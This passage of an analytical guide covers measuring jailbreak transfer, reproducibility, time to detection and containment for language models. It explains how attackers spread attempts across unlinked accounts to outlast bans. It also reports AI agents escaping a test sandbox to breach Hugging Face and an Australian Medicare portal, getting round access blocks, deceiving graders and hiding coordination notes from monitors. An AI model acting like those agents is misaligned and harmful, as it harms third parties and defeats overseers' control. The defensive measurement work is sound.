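A developer who wants to know whether a release is safer therefore needs both tests, with the same attacker and budget for the new search on each version. An attacker who doesn't care which model answers can avoid the problem of transfer by choosing a weaker one, since the prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* differ by more than a hundredfold.

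### The same model with different settings

An exploit may stop working on the model where a tester found it if the settings around the model change. Each configuration is in effect a separate target and can have its own row and column in a transfer matrix.

**System prompt.** Adding an instruction to the system prompt can block some attacks, as it did for Qwen3-Next in the STING tests. SPLX, which sells AI security testing, reports that its own "hardened" system prompt improved DeepSeek-V3.1's results in every category it tested, but this is weaker evidence than the STING result because SPLX has a commercial interest in the prompt. An exploit found without a system prompt may therefore fail in a finished product, and one found in a product may depend on that product's instructions.

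**Temperature.** A higher temperature makes a model's answers more random and its refusals less consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same harmful prompts with five random seeds. Depending on the model, 5–12% of prompts got both refusals and compliant answers at temperature 0, and 12–24% did at temperature 1.0. Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from the judge, not the model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt that models had refused at temperature 0. The share of prompts with at least one non-refusal rose with temperature. This variation helps an attacker who can try several times, as in the Microsoft team's best-of-49 experiment.

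Letting a model reason for longer doesn't reliably protect it from attacks. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more effort didn't make them more robust to its attacks. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that its attacks succeeded slightly less often on GPT-5-mini at high effort than at low, but it used only 50 requests, so the difference could easily be chance. Both studies used attacks aimed at the reasoning process itself, and extra reasoning may help least against such attacks.

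Results for prompt injection are more favourable. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,449 attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked on the version that reasons before answering and 35% on the version that doesn't. Some of the attacks were originally found on the reasoning version and none on the other, which should have biased the comparison against the reasoning version. But the two versions may differ in other ways, so the five-point difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

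**Tools.** In the same competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that call tools such as email or shopping functions, 3.1% on agents that operate a graphical interface, and 2.5% on coding agents. The order varied by model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time with a graphical interface and 8.9% with tool calls. Each kind of agent had its own scenarios, so the rates reflect both the tools and the difficulty of the tasks. Isolating a tool's effect would require running the same task with and without it.

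**App or API.** An API, the interface through which programs use a model, often gives an attacker more control than a chat app does. FAR.AI's three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed different access:

| Attack | Success rate | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for V3.2 | 100% | The user's message |
| Invented authority | 99.6% | The user's message and the system prompt |
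| Prefilled answer | 99.6% | The user's message, the system prompt and the start of the model's answer |

Of the three attacks, only the public jailbreak could be typed into an app that accepts only user messages. Struppek and colleagues ran all three through DeepSeek's API, so their results don't show whether that jailbreak would also get past an app's own system prompt and filters. A tester would have to run it in the app to find out.

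### Changes behind an unchanged name

A provider can update a model's weights, filters or hidden instructions without changing the name that customers see. Some providers offer dated versions with fixed weights, but the safeguards around them can still change. Two accounts can also face different safeguards on the same day if the provider has moved one to a stricter configuration. A red team's own attacks could trigger this during a test, so later attempts would face a harder target than earlier ones.

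When an exploit stops working under the same model name, the tester has to tell a real change from chance. If an exploit works on half of its runs, one success followed by one failure will happen a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. Eight successes in ten runs one week and none in ten the next would be strong evidence of a change, since chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 1,000. It wouldn't show what had changed, because a new filter, different weights or a restriction on the account could each have the same effect. Testing from a second account can help rule out an account restriction.

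A fixed panel of prompts, run at regular intervals, can reveal changes that no single exploit would. Chang and colleagues used success rates on 50 random jailbreak prompts to identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from, and were right 98% of the time. An outsider might be able to use this method to notice that a provider had replaced the underlying model. But they tested it only after reordering the safety training examples, and a provider that changed the safety data or added a filter could make the same base model look like a different one. The panel is most useful if the tester has recorded the date, settings and reported version of every earlier run.

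## Whether an exploit can be reproduced

To compare an exploit across wordings, models or dates, evaluators first need to know how reliably it works in the original setting. "Reproducible" can mean that the same exploit succeeds again in the same setting, that another team can get the published result by following the report, or that someone can rebuild the attack method from its paper. Even an exploit that works every time is hard to check if the report omits the model version. Full documentation also doesn't guarantee reliability, since a fully documented exploit may work in only one of twenty runs.

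### Running the same exploit again

The reproduction rate measures how reliable an exploit is in one setting:

reproduction rate = successful reruns ÷ all reruns

Each rerun uses the same text, model version and settings, and starts a new conversation so that earlier messages can't influence the answer. Exploits that take several messages are harder to rerun, because the target's replies vary and the attacker's next message may no longer fit. The tester should state whether the later messages were fixed or adapted to the replies.

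In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured how often individual attacks succeed when repeated. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks on a simulated application that also ran on GPT-4o, then ran each attack 50 times with identical wording and no chat history. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. Running each attack once would have given about the same average success rate but couldn't have separated the two groups.

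Freenor and colleagues then gave a model pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and asked it to improve the instructions for writing attacks. The new instructions produced more reliable attacks than instructions based on pairs from single tries, which suggests that the repeated runs measured real differences between attacks. Some of the variation may still come from the judge, which was also GPT-4o at temperature 1.

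The results for a single prompt can vary widely. Angell and colleagues compared the highest and lowest of ten judge scores for each jailbreak prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. For most prompts, the two scores were the same or close. But they differed by at least 0.75 for about a quarter of prompts, including nearly one in five that received both a 0 and a 1.

If an exploit succeeds on 10% of its runs, ten runs will include both a success and a failure about 65% of the time. Seeing both outcomes is a good reason not to rely on a single run, but it doesn't measure the reproduction rate or mean that the exploit works half the time.

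A single run is more reliable for ordinary harmful requests, because models refuse most of them consistently. In *The Instability of Safety*, one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The study recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Those are probably too few samples for an exploit, which is more likely to be borderline. Requests for copyrighted text, which were often borderline for the model, had far less stable results than the rest.

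One failed rerun is weak evidence that an exploit doesn't work. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, none of 50 unmodified requests succeeded against Llama 2 on a single try, according to a model judge. With 100 tries each, 25 succeeded at least once according to the same judge, and about 21 according to an informal manual check.

### How many reruns are enough

Suppose an exploit succeeds on 7 of 10 reruns. The measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range. For a measured rate r over n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

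[r + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With r = 0.7 and n = 10, this gives 0.645 ± 0.248, or roughly 40% to 90%. More runs narrow the interval slowly:

| Successful reruns | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |

Ten reruns are enough to show that an exploit wasn't a fluke, but detecting a modest change in its success rate takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% between two model versions, a tester needs about 93 runs on each.

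The interval assumes that the runs are independent and that nothing changes between them. It also assumes that the tester excludes the success that revealed the exploit, since counting it would bias the rate upwards.

### Why the best exploit looks better than it is

Red teams often run many exploits a few times each and report the most reliable one. Suppose a team has 100 exploits, each with a true reproduction rate of 50%, and runs each ten times. By luck alone, the exploit with the most successes will succeed on nearly nine of its ten runs on average. That exploit will succeed about half the time if the team reruns it.

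Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is smaller when the exploits really do differ, because the best result then partly reflects a better exploit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when someone picks the best-measured of K candidates:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is how many standard deviations the best of K results lies above the average. It is about 1.87 for 20 candidates if the results are normally distributed.

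Suppose 20 exploits have true success rates that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Running each exploit ten times adds about as much random variation again, so the measured rates have a standard deviation (σ) of about 21 points, and true differences account for about half of their variance (h² ≈ 0.5). The exploit with the highest measured rate will score about 90%, but its true rate will be only about 70%.

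The team can remove this bias by choosing the exploit first, then rerunning it and reporting only the new result, because the luck that made the exploit look best doesn't carry over to new runs. If the team reruns five finalists and reports the best of those, some of the bias returns. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied a similar problem, in which developers try many prompts and report the best one's benchmark score. Its correction, which relies on held-out data, left an average error of less than 0.1 percentage points.

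Keeping the exploits secret doesn't prevent the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that private benchmarks have the same problem, since it comes from sampling noise. Fresh reruns can't correct a judge that consistently labels harmless answers as harmful, so a person should read the responses.

### Whether another team can obtain the result

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic. The original paper illustrated the attack with a truncated response that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses, and found no usable information about explosives when they read GPT-4's responses in full.

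This is good evidence that the excerpt was misleading. It is weaker evidence about the 43%, because Souly and colleagues describe their reproduction only in general terms and the two teams may have disagreed about what counts as success. Publishing the full responses would have let readers judge for themselves.

A vague model name can also make a result impossible to check. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences. Of these, 53 didn't identify the model precisely enough for others to reproduce the work, and none of the 53 discussed the problem.

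Researchers hid a secret key in a model's system prompt and used 16 kinds of attack to extract it, with about 1,000 attempts per model version. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. Open models can vary even more, because distributors often compress them by storing their parameters less precisely. Attacks on two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B from different sources succeeded 15.5% and 58.2% of the time. Reporting only "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" therefore omits the copy's source, which could change the success rate almost fourfold.

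### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

A published attack method is usually a procedure for generating prompts, so checking it requires working code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) automated the coding with three AI agents. A planner reads the paper that describes the attack, including its appendices, and writes a detailed specification. A coder turns the specification into a program, and an auditor compares the two line by line and sends back corrections. When the original authors have published usable code, the agents consult it for details that the paper leaves out.

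The system then runs the rebuilt attack on the paper's dataset and target model, using the original judge where practical. If the success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, another agent looks for the cause and tries once to fix it.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but high and low results cancel out in that figure. Ignoring direction, the average gap was just under six points. Eighteen attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed by more than ten. The gaps ranged from 16 points below to 20 above.

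The repair step also raises the average, because it applies only to attacks that do worse than published. It ran on six attacks, and without it the average would have been one to two points below zero. A rebuilt attack that does much better than the original is also an imperfect copy. In the case with the 20-point gap, Fang and colleagues credit the improvement partly to stronger retries, which gave the rebuilt version more chances to succeed.

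Published code makes a large difference for complicated attacks. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with a published average of 77.0%. The code added almost 49 percentage points for GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack. These five attacks aren't representative, since some were chosen for their large gaps, but the full set of 30 shows a similar pattern. The eight attacks without usable code fell about 4.5 points short of their published rates on average, while the other 22 exceeded theirs by about two.

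A reconstruction can fail even if the original result was correct. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner with a different model, the success rate of the rebuilt GTA attack fell from 100% to 46%. A rebuilt attack can also match the original's success rate without being a faithful copy, especially when both rates are near 100%, so Fang and colleagues also compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code on eight criteria, such as control flow, prompts and search budget. All four passed, including one whose success rate was 13.5 points higher than the original's.

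The core logic of the attack that fell 16 points short already matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect the gap came from details such as message formatting and default limits on response length, which authors may not think worth reporting.

### What an exploit record holds

An appendix to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* lists the minimum that another researcher needs to repeat an evaluation. Adapted to a single exploit, and with the reruns added, the record should hold:

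- **Target:** the exact model version and source, its numerical precision if it is an open model, the date, and whether the attacker used an app or an API.
- **Settings:** the system prompt, temperature, random seed, response limit, tools and any known filters.
- **Conversation:** every message and response in order and in full, with any code that generated the prompts.
- **Judge:** the success criterion, the judge's version and instructions, its original scores, and the result of any human check.
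- **Failed tries:** the number before the first success, including failed calls and retries, and the rule for stopping.
- **Reruns:** the number of fresh runs and successes after the team selected the exploit.

A record of failed attempts shows how much searching the exploit took. Without it, a prompt that worked on the first attempt looks the same as the best of 10,000 attempts. The seed is also worth recording, but it won't guarantee the same output, since hosted models can give different answers even at temperature 0.

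Keeping such a record takes planning. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* acknowledges that its own experiments lack saved attempt histories for each request.

### Publishing exploits or withholding them

A record complete enough to reproduce an exploit can also be used to carry out the attack. Fang and colleagues released their code and acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier as well as help defenders.

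The main argument for publishing exploits is that outsiders can check the reported results for mistakes. Companies that sell models or red-teaming services have an interest in those results, and a reader who sees only a success rate has to trust the company. Publication also lets other developers test their own systems, since many exploits work on more than one company's model.

The argument for withholding an exploit is strongest when it still works and could help someone cause serious harm. Publishing it saves attackers from having to find it themselves, as did a public jailbreak that also worked on DeepSeek's next model. Developers of hosted models, unlike developers of open ones, can block the exploit before it is published, but the underlying technique may still work after the fix.

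The results from *Jailbreak Foundry* suggest that publishing a method without its code gives little protection against simple attacks, because an automated system can often rebuild them from the text. Withholding the code may delay the use of complicated attacks, but it also makes them harder to check. A research group should therefore decide whether the description is safe to publish, as well as the code.

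*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a review of a jailbreak dataset. The reviewer noticed that the authors seemed to have released their data on ordinary harmful requests but not on hazardous biology, and asked for the biology data and the failed attempts. Failed attempts are usually safer to release and would let readers see how often the attacks failed, although some might work on weaker models. The successful biology attacks are the hardest to justify publishing, but their success also matters most.

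Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing with less dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so publishing a model's answers gives attackers little they couldn't easily find. Such requests can test a general technique, but they can't show whether an exploit gets past a specialised filter for biological weapons.

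Confidential verification is a reasonable compromise for dangerous exploits. The red team gives the full records to an independent checker, such as a government institute, and publishes a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the records, so the team can't alter them later unnoticed. The checker picks a random sample of exploits so the team can't offer only its best ones. It then reruns each sampled exploit an agreed number of times, has people read the responses, and publishes the reproduction rates without the prompts.

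This arrangement requires the developer to keep the tested version available, with the same safeguards, until the checker has finished. Even a well-resourced checker can fail without the right version, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. The checker should also be free to publish results the developer dislikes, and the developer's review should be limited to removing dangerous details. Readers would still have to trust the checker, but would no longer have to rely only on the developer or the team that attacked the model.

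## Time to detection

Even an exploit that works every time does limited damage if the defender notices the attack early. Time to detection is the time from the start of an attack until the defender identifies it. Both the start and the detection need a precise definition, because a company can truthfully report minutes or hours for the same attack depending on which events it uses to mark them.

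### Four events to record

In an invented attack on a chatbot, the log shows four events:

| Event | Time | Attempts so far | Harmful answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hostile attempt | 09:00 | 1 | 0 |
| First automatic flag | 09:12 | 40 | 0 |
| First success | 10:00 | 200 | 1 |
| An analyst who can close the account identifies the attack | 15:00 | 1,200 | 9 |

The time to detection is six hours. The first flag came after 12 minutes, but nobody acted on it, so using that time would measure only the filter, not the whole defence. Measured from the first success, the time to detection is five hours, which is how long the attacker had a working exploit before anyone knew. Detection by an automated system also counts if the system can suspend the account itself.

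Agents can do serious damage between a flag and an identification. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to OpenAI, its monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about agents inside the company's own research systems, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a server.

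An earlier alert reached staff on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to an internal software store. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. An incident record should therefore state what responders concluded as well as when they investigated.

The number of hours before detection is also a poor measure of how much an attacker can do in that time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at sustained rates of several operations per second. If detection takes an hour, an attacker making two requests a second can make 7,200 requests, compared with 60 for a person typing one message a minute.

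The number of attempts before detection shows how many chances the attacker had. The number of harmful answers is closer to the damage, since one complete answer may do more harm than 1,000 failed attempts. A report should give the delay in time, attempts, and harmful answers.

### Attacks that nobody notices

If an exercise ends before the defender notices the attack, the time to detection is censored. Suppose a red team runs ten exercises of up to 200 attempts each. The defender detects four of the attacks, after 20, 50, 80 and 150 attempts, and misses the other six. The average for the four detected attacks is 75 attempts, which makes the monitoring look much better than it is. The median across all ten exercises is more than 200 attempts, because the defender detected fewer than half of the attacks within 200.

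The Kaplan–Meier estimator can combine exercises that end at different points, but it assumes that when an exercise ends is unrelated to how soon the defender would have detected the attack. That assumption is doubtful here, because an attacker who succeeds quickly and leaves may also be the one the defender was least likely to catch. It's safer to report how many attacks the defender detected before any success, how many succeeded before being detected, and how many ended with neither success nor detection.

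### Blocking one response and recognising a campaign

A filter that blocks a harmful answer stops only that attempt, and the attacker can send another message. The defender has to combine evidence from many messages, and often from several conversations or accounts, to recognise a campaign.

Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of honest users' messages and 5% of an attacker's. After 100 messages, about 10% of honest users have at least one flag, but fewer than 2 in 10,000 have three or more, compared with 88% of attackers. If the attacker spreads the same 100 messages evenly over 20 accounts, however, the chance that at least one account collects three flags is about 2%.

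The espionage group described by Anthropic split its attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Its operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic says that the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

During the intrusion at Hugging Face, several security layers produced signals, but nothing connected them or raised their severity enough, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later report. SANS's *SEC536*, a course on attacking AI systems, describes the early probes as low-confidence signals that each fell below the threshold for escalation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security signals did surface the attack by correlating them.

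A campaign can also involve many agents with no account in common. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the activity between 7 and 13 July. They coordinated through an improvised message board, at first by hiding notes in folder names, so someone reading one agent's log might see only an oddly named folder.

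### The race between a success and a ban

Campaign monitoring protects people only if it stops the attacker before an attempt succeeds. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s = 0.001 and is flagged with probability f = 0.05, that no successful attempt is flagged, and that the fifth flag closes the account.

Most attempts produce neither a success nor a flag, and these don't affect the outcome. Among the rest, the share of successes is s ÷ (s + f), or 1 in 51. The probability that five flags come before the first success is (50 ÷ 51)^5, or about 91%, so the attacker succeeds before the fifth flag about 9% of the time.

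With m accounts that the provider hasn't linked, and k flags per ban, the attacker can collect k × m flags before running out of accounts:

P(success before the last ban) = 1 − [f ÷ (s + f)]^(k × m)

For 20 accounts, that is 1 − (50 ÷ 51)^100, or about 86%. The safeguards on each message are as strong as before, but the attacker now gets about 2,000 attempts instead of 100.

Linking accounts can remove this advantage, depending on what the provider does with the links:

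| Accounts | What the provider does | Chance that the attacker succeeds first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closes it at the fifth flag | 9% |
| 20, unlinked | Closes each at its own fifth flag | 86% |
| 20, linked in four groups of five | Adds up the flags in each group and closes the group at the fifth | 33% |
| 20, all linked | Closes all of them when any one reaches five flags | About 50% |
| 20, all linked | Adds up all the flags and closes every account at the fifth | 9% |

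The 50% figure applies to an attacker who rotates evenly among the accounts. On average, about 36 flags accumulate across the accounts before any one of them has five. A provider that knows which accounts belong together but still counts their flags separately therefore loses much of the benefit of knowing it.

The calculation assumes that the probabilities are the same for every attempt, that attempts are independent, that flags never expire, and that the ban is immediate. If an attacker learns to avoid flags and halves f, the chance for a single account rises from 9% to 18%. If the fifth flag only puts the account in a review queue, and a script makes another 1,000 attempts before a reviewer closes the account, the chance rises from 9% to 67%.

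Stricter rules also catch more honest users. If 0.1% of harmless messages are wrongly flagged, someone who sends 5,000 of them has a 56% chance of collecting at least five flags. If the provider mistakenly links 20 colleagues who share an office network and send 1,000 harmless messages each, their pooled flags will almost certainly reach five. Letting flags expire or having a person review each case protects these users, but gives patient attackers more attempts.

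Published attacks don't always test whether the attacker would be detected and banned before succeeding. The $330 automated attack from Davies and colleagues raised very many flags but ran on accounts exempt from bans, so its success does not show what a fully enforced system would allow.

### Detectors that fall behind

A detector won't keep flagging the same share of jailbreaks for months, because attackers change their methods. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this decline with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

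Retraining the detector every week nearly eliminated the problem. Piet and colleagues compared three approaches, each set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts:

| Approach after the first month | Jailbreaks missed over the whole period |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 4.2% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 0.3% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 0.3% |

The third result is surprising because a detector that learns from its own verdicts could reinforce its own mistakes. Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of each week's new ones and learn from them. It also needed enough human labels at the start. With only one week of human labels instead of a month, and a looser limit of 1% false alarms, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for the detector that never retrained and 99.8%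 for the one with fresh human labels.

Self-training can't be expected to help with an attack so unfamiliar that the detector confidently labels it harmless. For these, Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it reads:

1. A filter picks out prompts that led the model to give a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
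3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that surrounding text and sends each version to a test model.
4. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the surrounding text a jailbreak.

Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. The retrained detector missed only 0.2% of all jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate. The order reversed for two automated attacks that were absent from the training data:

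| Attack | Caught by the retrained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN, which also searches for jailbreak text automatically | 10% | 51% |

These figures are shares of the attacks that produced harmful answers. Active monitoring starts only once such an answer exists, so the first user of a new jailbreak will already have the answer unless the provider withholds it. The main benefit of monitoring is catching later uses of the same technique.

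False alarms also affect how soon a person can identify an attack. If a service handles a million harmless messages a day, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate sends 10,000 of them to reviewers, and one with a 0.1% rate sends 1,000. If the detector also flags 100 real jailbreaks that day, reviewers would read about 100 false alarms for each real case at the higher rate and 10 at the lower.

A detector would probably decay faster against a determined attacker than these figures show. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, and left out attacks that take several messages. Their data also partly simulates how jailbreaks spread. About 3,000 of the 3,900 prompts come from 76 templates on a public website, sampled by each template's vote count and how quickly it was gaining votes. The study is good evidence that an unattended detector gets worse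 even when nobody is deliberately attacking it, but the rate of decay may be quite different for a current system.

### Three dated incidents

Few companies publish enough dates to calculate a time to detection. The table covers three incidents, with times in UTC where the sources give them.

| Incident | Who acted | Start | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, against about 30 organisations | People, directing AI agents | Unknown | Mid-September 2025, exact date unknown | November 2025 |
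| Intrusion at Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents, acting on their own | 11 July 2026, 04:38 | Hugging Face: by 13 July, exact time unknown. OpenAI: 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July. OpenAI: 21 July |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | An OpenAI agent, acting on its own | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI: mid-August, exact date unknown. Australian government: told by email, read on 11 September | By 24 September 2026 |

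Anthropic's account of the espionage carried out with Claude Code gives no start date, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took. It describes a typical sequence in which Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. A one-day delay in detection would leave time for several such sequences, even if they ran one after another.

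**Hugging Face.** The start time in the table is when a Hugging Face production server first disclosed internal data to an agent. According to noze, the attackers' last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The company therefore detected the intrusion in less than 58 hours. The agents took about 12,700 actions on those three days, many of them over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

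OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, or twelve days counting from the agents' first internet access on 8 July. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's systems, six days after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies then compared what they knew.

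OpenAI says that its newly deployed monitoring, which covers agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a test on one past incident can't measure how many false alarms the monitor would raise in an ordinary week, and staff had already judged one real alert not serious enough to stop the tests. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. This target covers only the last part of the time to detection, because it excludes the time between the start of the activity and the flag.

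The AI Incident Database describes an agent that was researching public spending on medicines and reportedly got around repeated access blocks on an Australian Medicare portal. The blocks stopped individual requests, but the government learned of the breach from OpenAI. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest dates, drawing on OpenAI's own account and press reports. OpenAI found the activity about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face incident. It emailed a public inbox at the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence directorate on 15 September, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September.

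The government's own monitoring had not detected the breach after 85 days, when an email alerted staff to it. Its time to detection is therefore censored at 85 days, because we can't know whether staff would later have found the breach by themselves.

### Incidents and blind exercises

In a blind exercise, a red team attacks a live system without warning the people who monitor it. The testers know when the attack began, how many attempts they made and which attacks nobody noticed. Investigators of a real incident often have to work out when the attack began from incomplete logs, and incident records don't include attacks that nobody noticed.

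Average detection times can be misleading because they leave out undetected attacks. If a company detects 10 of 100 attacks, each within a day, and never finds the other 90, its average delay is at most one day. If it then searches its old logs and finds 20 attacks from two months earlier, the average rises to about 40 days, even though the company now knows more than before. The Medicare breach came to light through such a search, and OpenAI's record would look better if the company had never done it.

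The two OpenAI incidents also differ from the attacks that a red team imitates. The Hugging Face agents were trying to solve test problems, with the production safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. OpenAI found that the agents sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. An outside attacker would face more safeguards but would also have more reason to hide. The nine days are therefore evidence about OpenAI's monitoring of its own research at the time, but they give little indication of how quickly the company would catch a malicious customer.

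Real incidents test things that exercises tend to miss, such as whether staff take an ambiguous alert seriously or read a shared inbox. They can also last much longer, so a two-week exercise would record a breach like the one in June only as "more than 14 days". Red teams can make exercises more realistic by running some slow campaigns over several months, using unannounced accounts that can be banned like any other, and by starting some of the faster campaigns on a Friday night.

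## Time to containment

Time to containment is the time from detection of an attack until the exploit no longer works for the attacker. A detected exploit keeps working until the defender closes the attacker's account, blocks the technique or withdraws the model.

### Five steps and an exposure window

Containing an exploit takes five steps: confirming the report, rating its severity, limiting access, deploying a fix and verifying the fix. Each needs its own clock, because a company can be quick at one and slow at another. In the invented chatbot attack from the previous section, the attacker first succeeded at 10:00 and an analyst identified the attack at 15:00. The response might then go like this:

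| Step | Finished | Time since detection |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm: staff reproduce the exploit | Day 1, 15:40 | 40 minutes |
| Rate its severity | Day 1, 16:30 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Limit access: close the attacker's account | Day 1, 16:45 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Deploy a fix: a retrained filter goes live | Day 2, 18:00 | 27 hours |
| Verify the fix: the exploit and its variants fail | Day 3, 15:00 | 48 hours |

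The time to containment is 1 hour 45 minutes for an attacker with one account. An attacker with a spare account can keep using the exploit until the filter goes live, 27 hours after detection.

The exposure window runs from the first successful use of an exploit until it no longer works for anyone. Here it lasted 32 hours, from 10:00 on the first day to 18:00 on the second, including five hours before detection. If nobody knows when the first success happened, measuring from the release date of the vulnerable version gives the longest possible window. If a variant still works when the record ends, the window is censored.

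Confirming a report means reproducing the exploit. Staff need enough reruns to avoid dismissing an unreliable exploit as a false report.

Outside researchers may also struggle to get a report accepted. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. Even so, FAR.AI finds that developers dispute the severity of its reports, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI is describing disputes in which it is a party, but researchers with fewer contacts probably fare worse.

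The developer of a hosted model can limit access by closing accounts, admitting only verified users or withdrawing the model. These measures don't affect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so the exposure window for the DeepSeek-V4-Pro jailbreak may never close.

A company doesn't know whether a fix has contained an attack until someone has tested it. This verification step is easy to leave out of a timeline because the fix is already live. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't check OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5, so it remained uncertain whether that fix worked.

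### Rapid response

A developer can retrain a filter to recognise a new attack, but may at first have only one or two examples to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed generating variants of these examples. A language model reads a successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The developer then trains an input filter on the original, the variants and ordinary harmless messages.

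Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), each behind the same open filter. They generated 1,000 variants for each kind. After the filter had learned from one real example of each kind, the average attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered versions that the filter had not seen. In one test of altered versions, the filter was trained on requests in two simple codes and then tested on requests in Morse code.

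Much of the benefit came from the generated variants. The average attack success rate over both sets of tests was 12% after training on the single examples alone, and about 1.3% with the full number of variants. In a simpler defence, a language model wrote text patterns that match known attacks. This cut success rates more than 15-fold on attacks of the same kinds, but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions.

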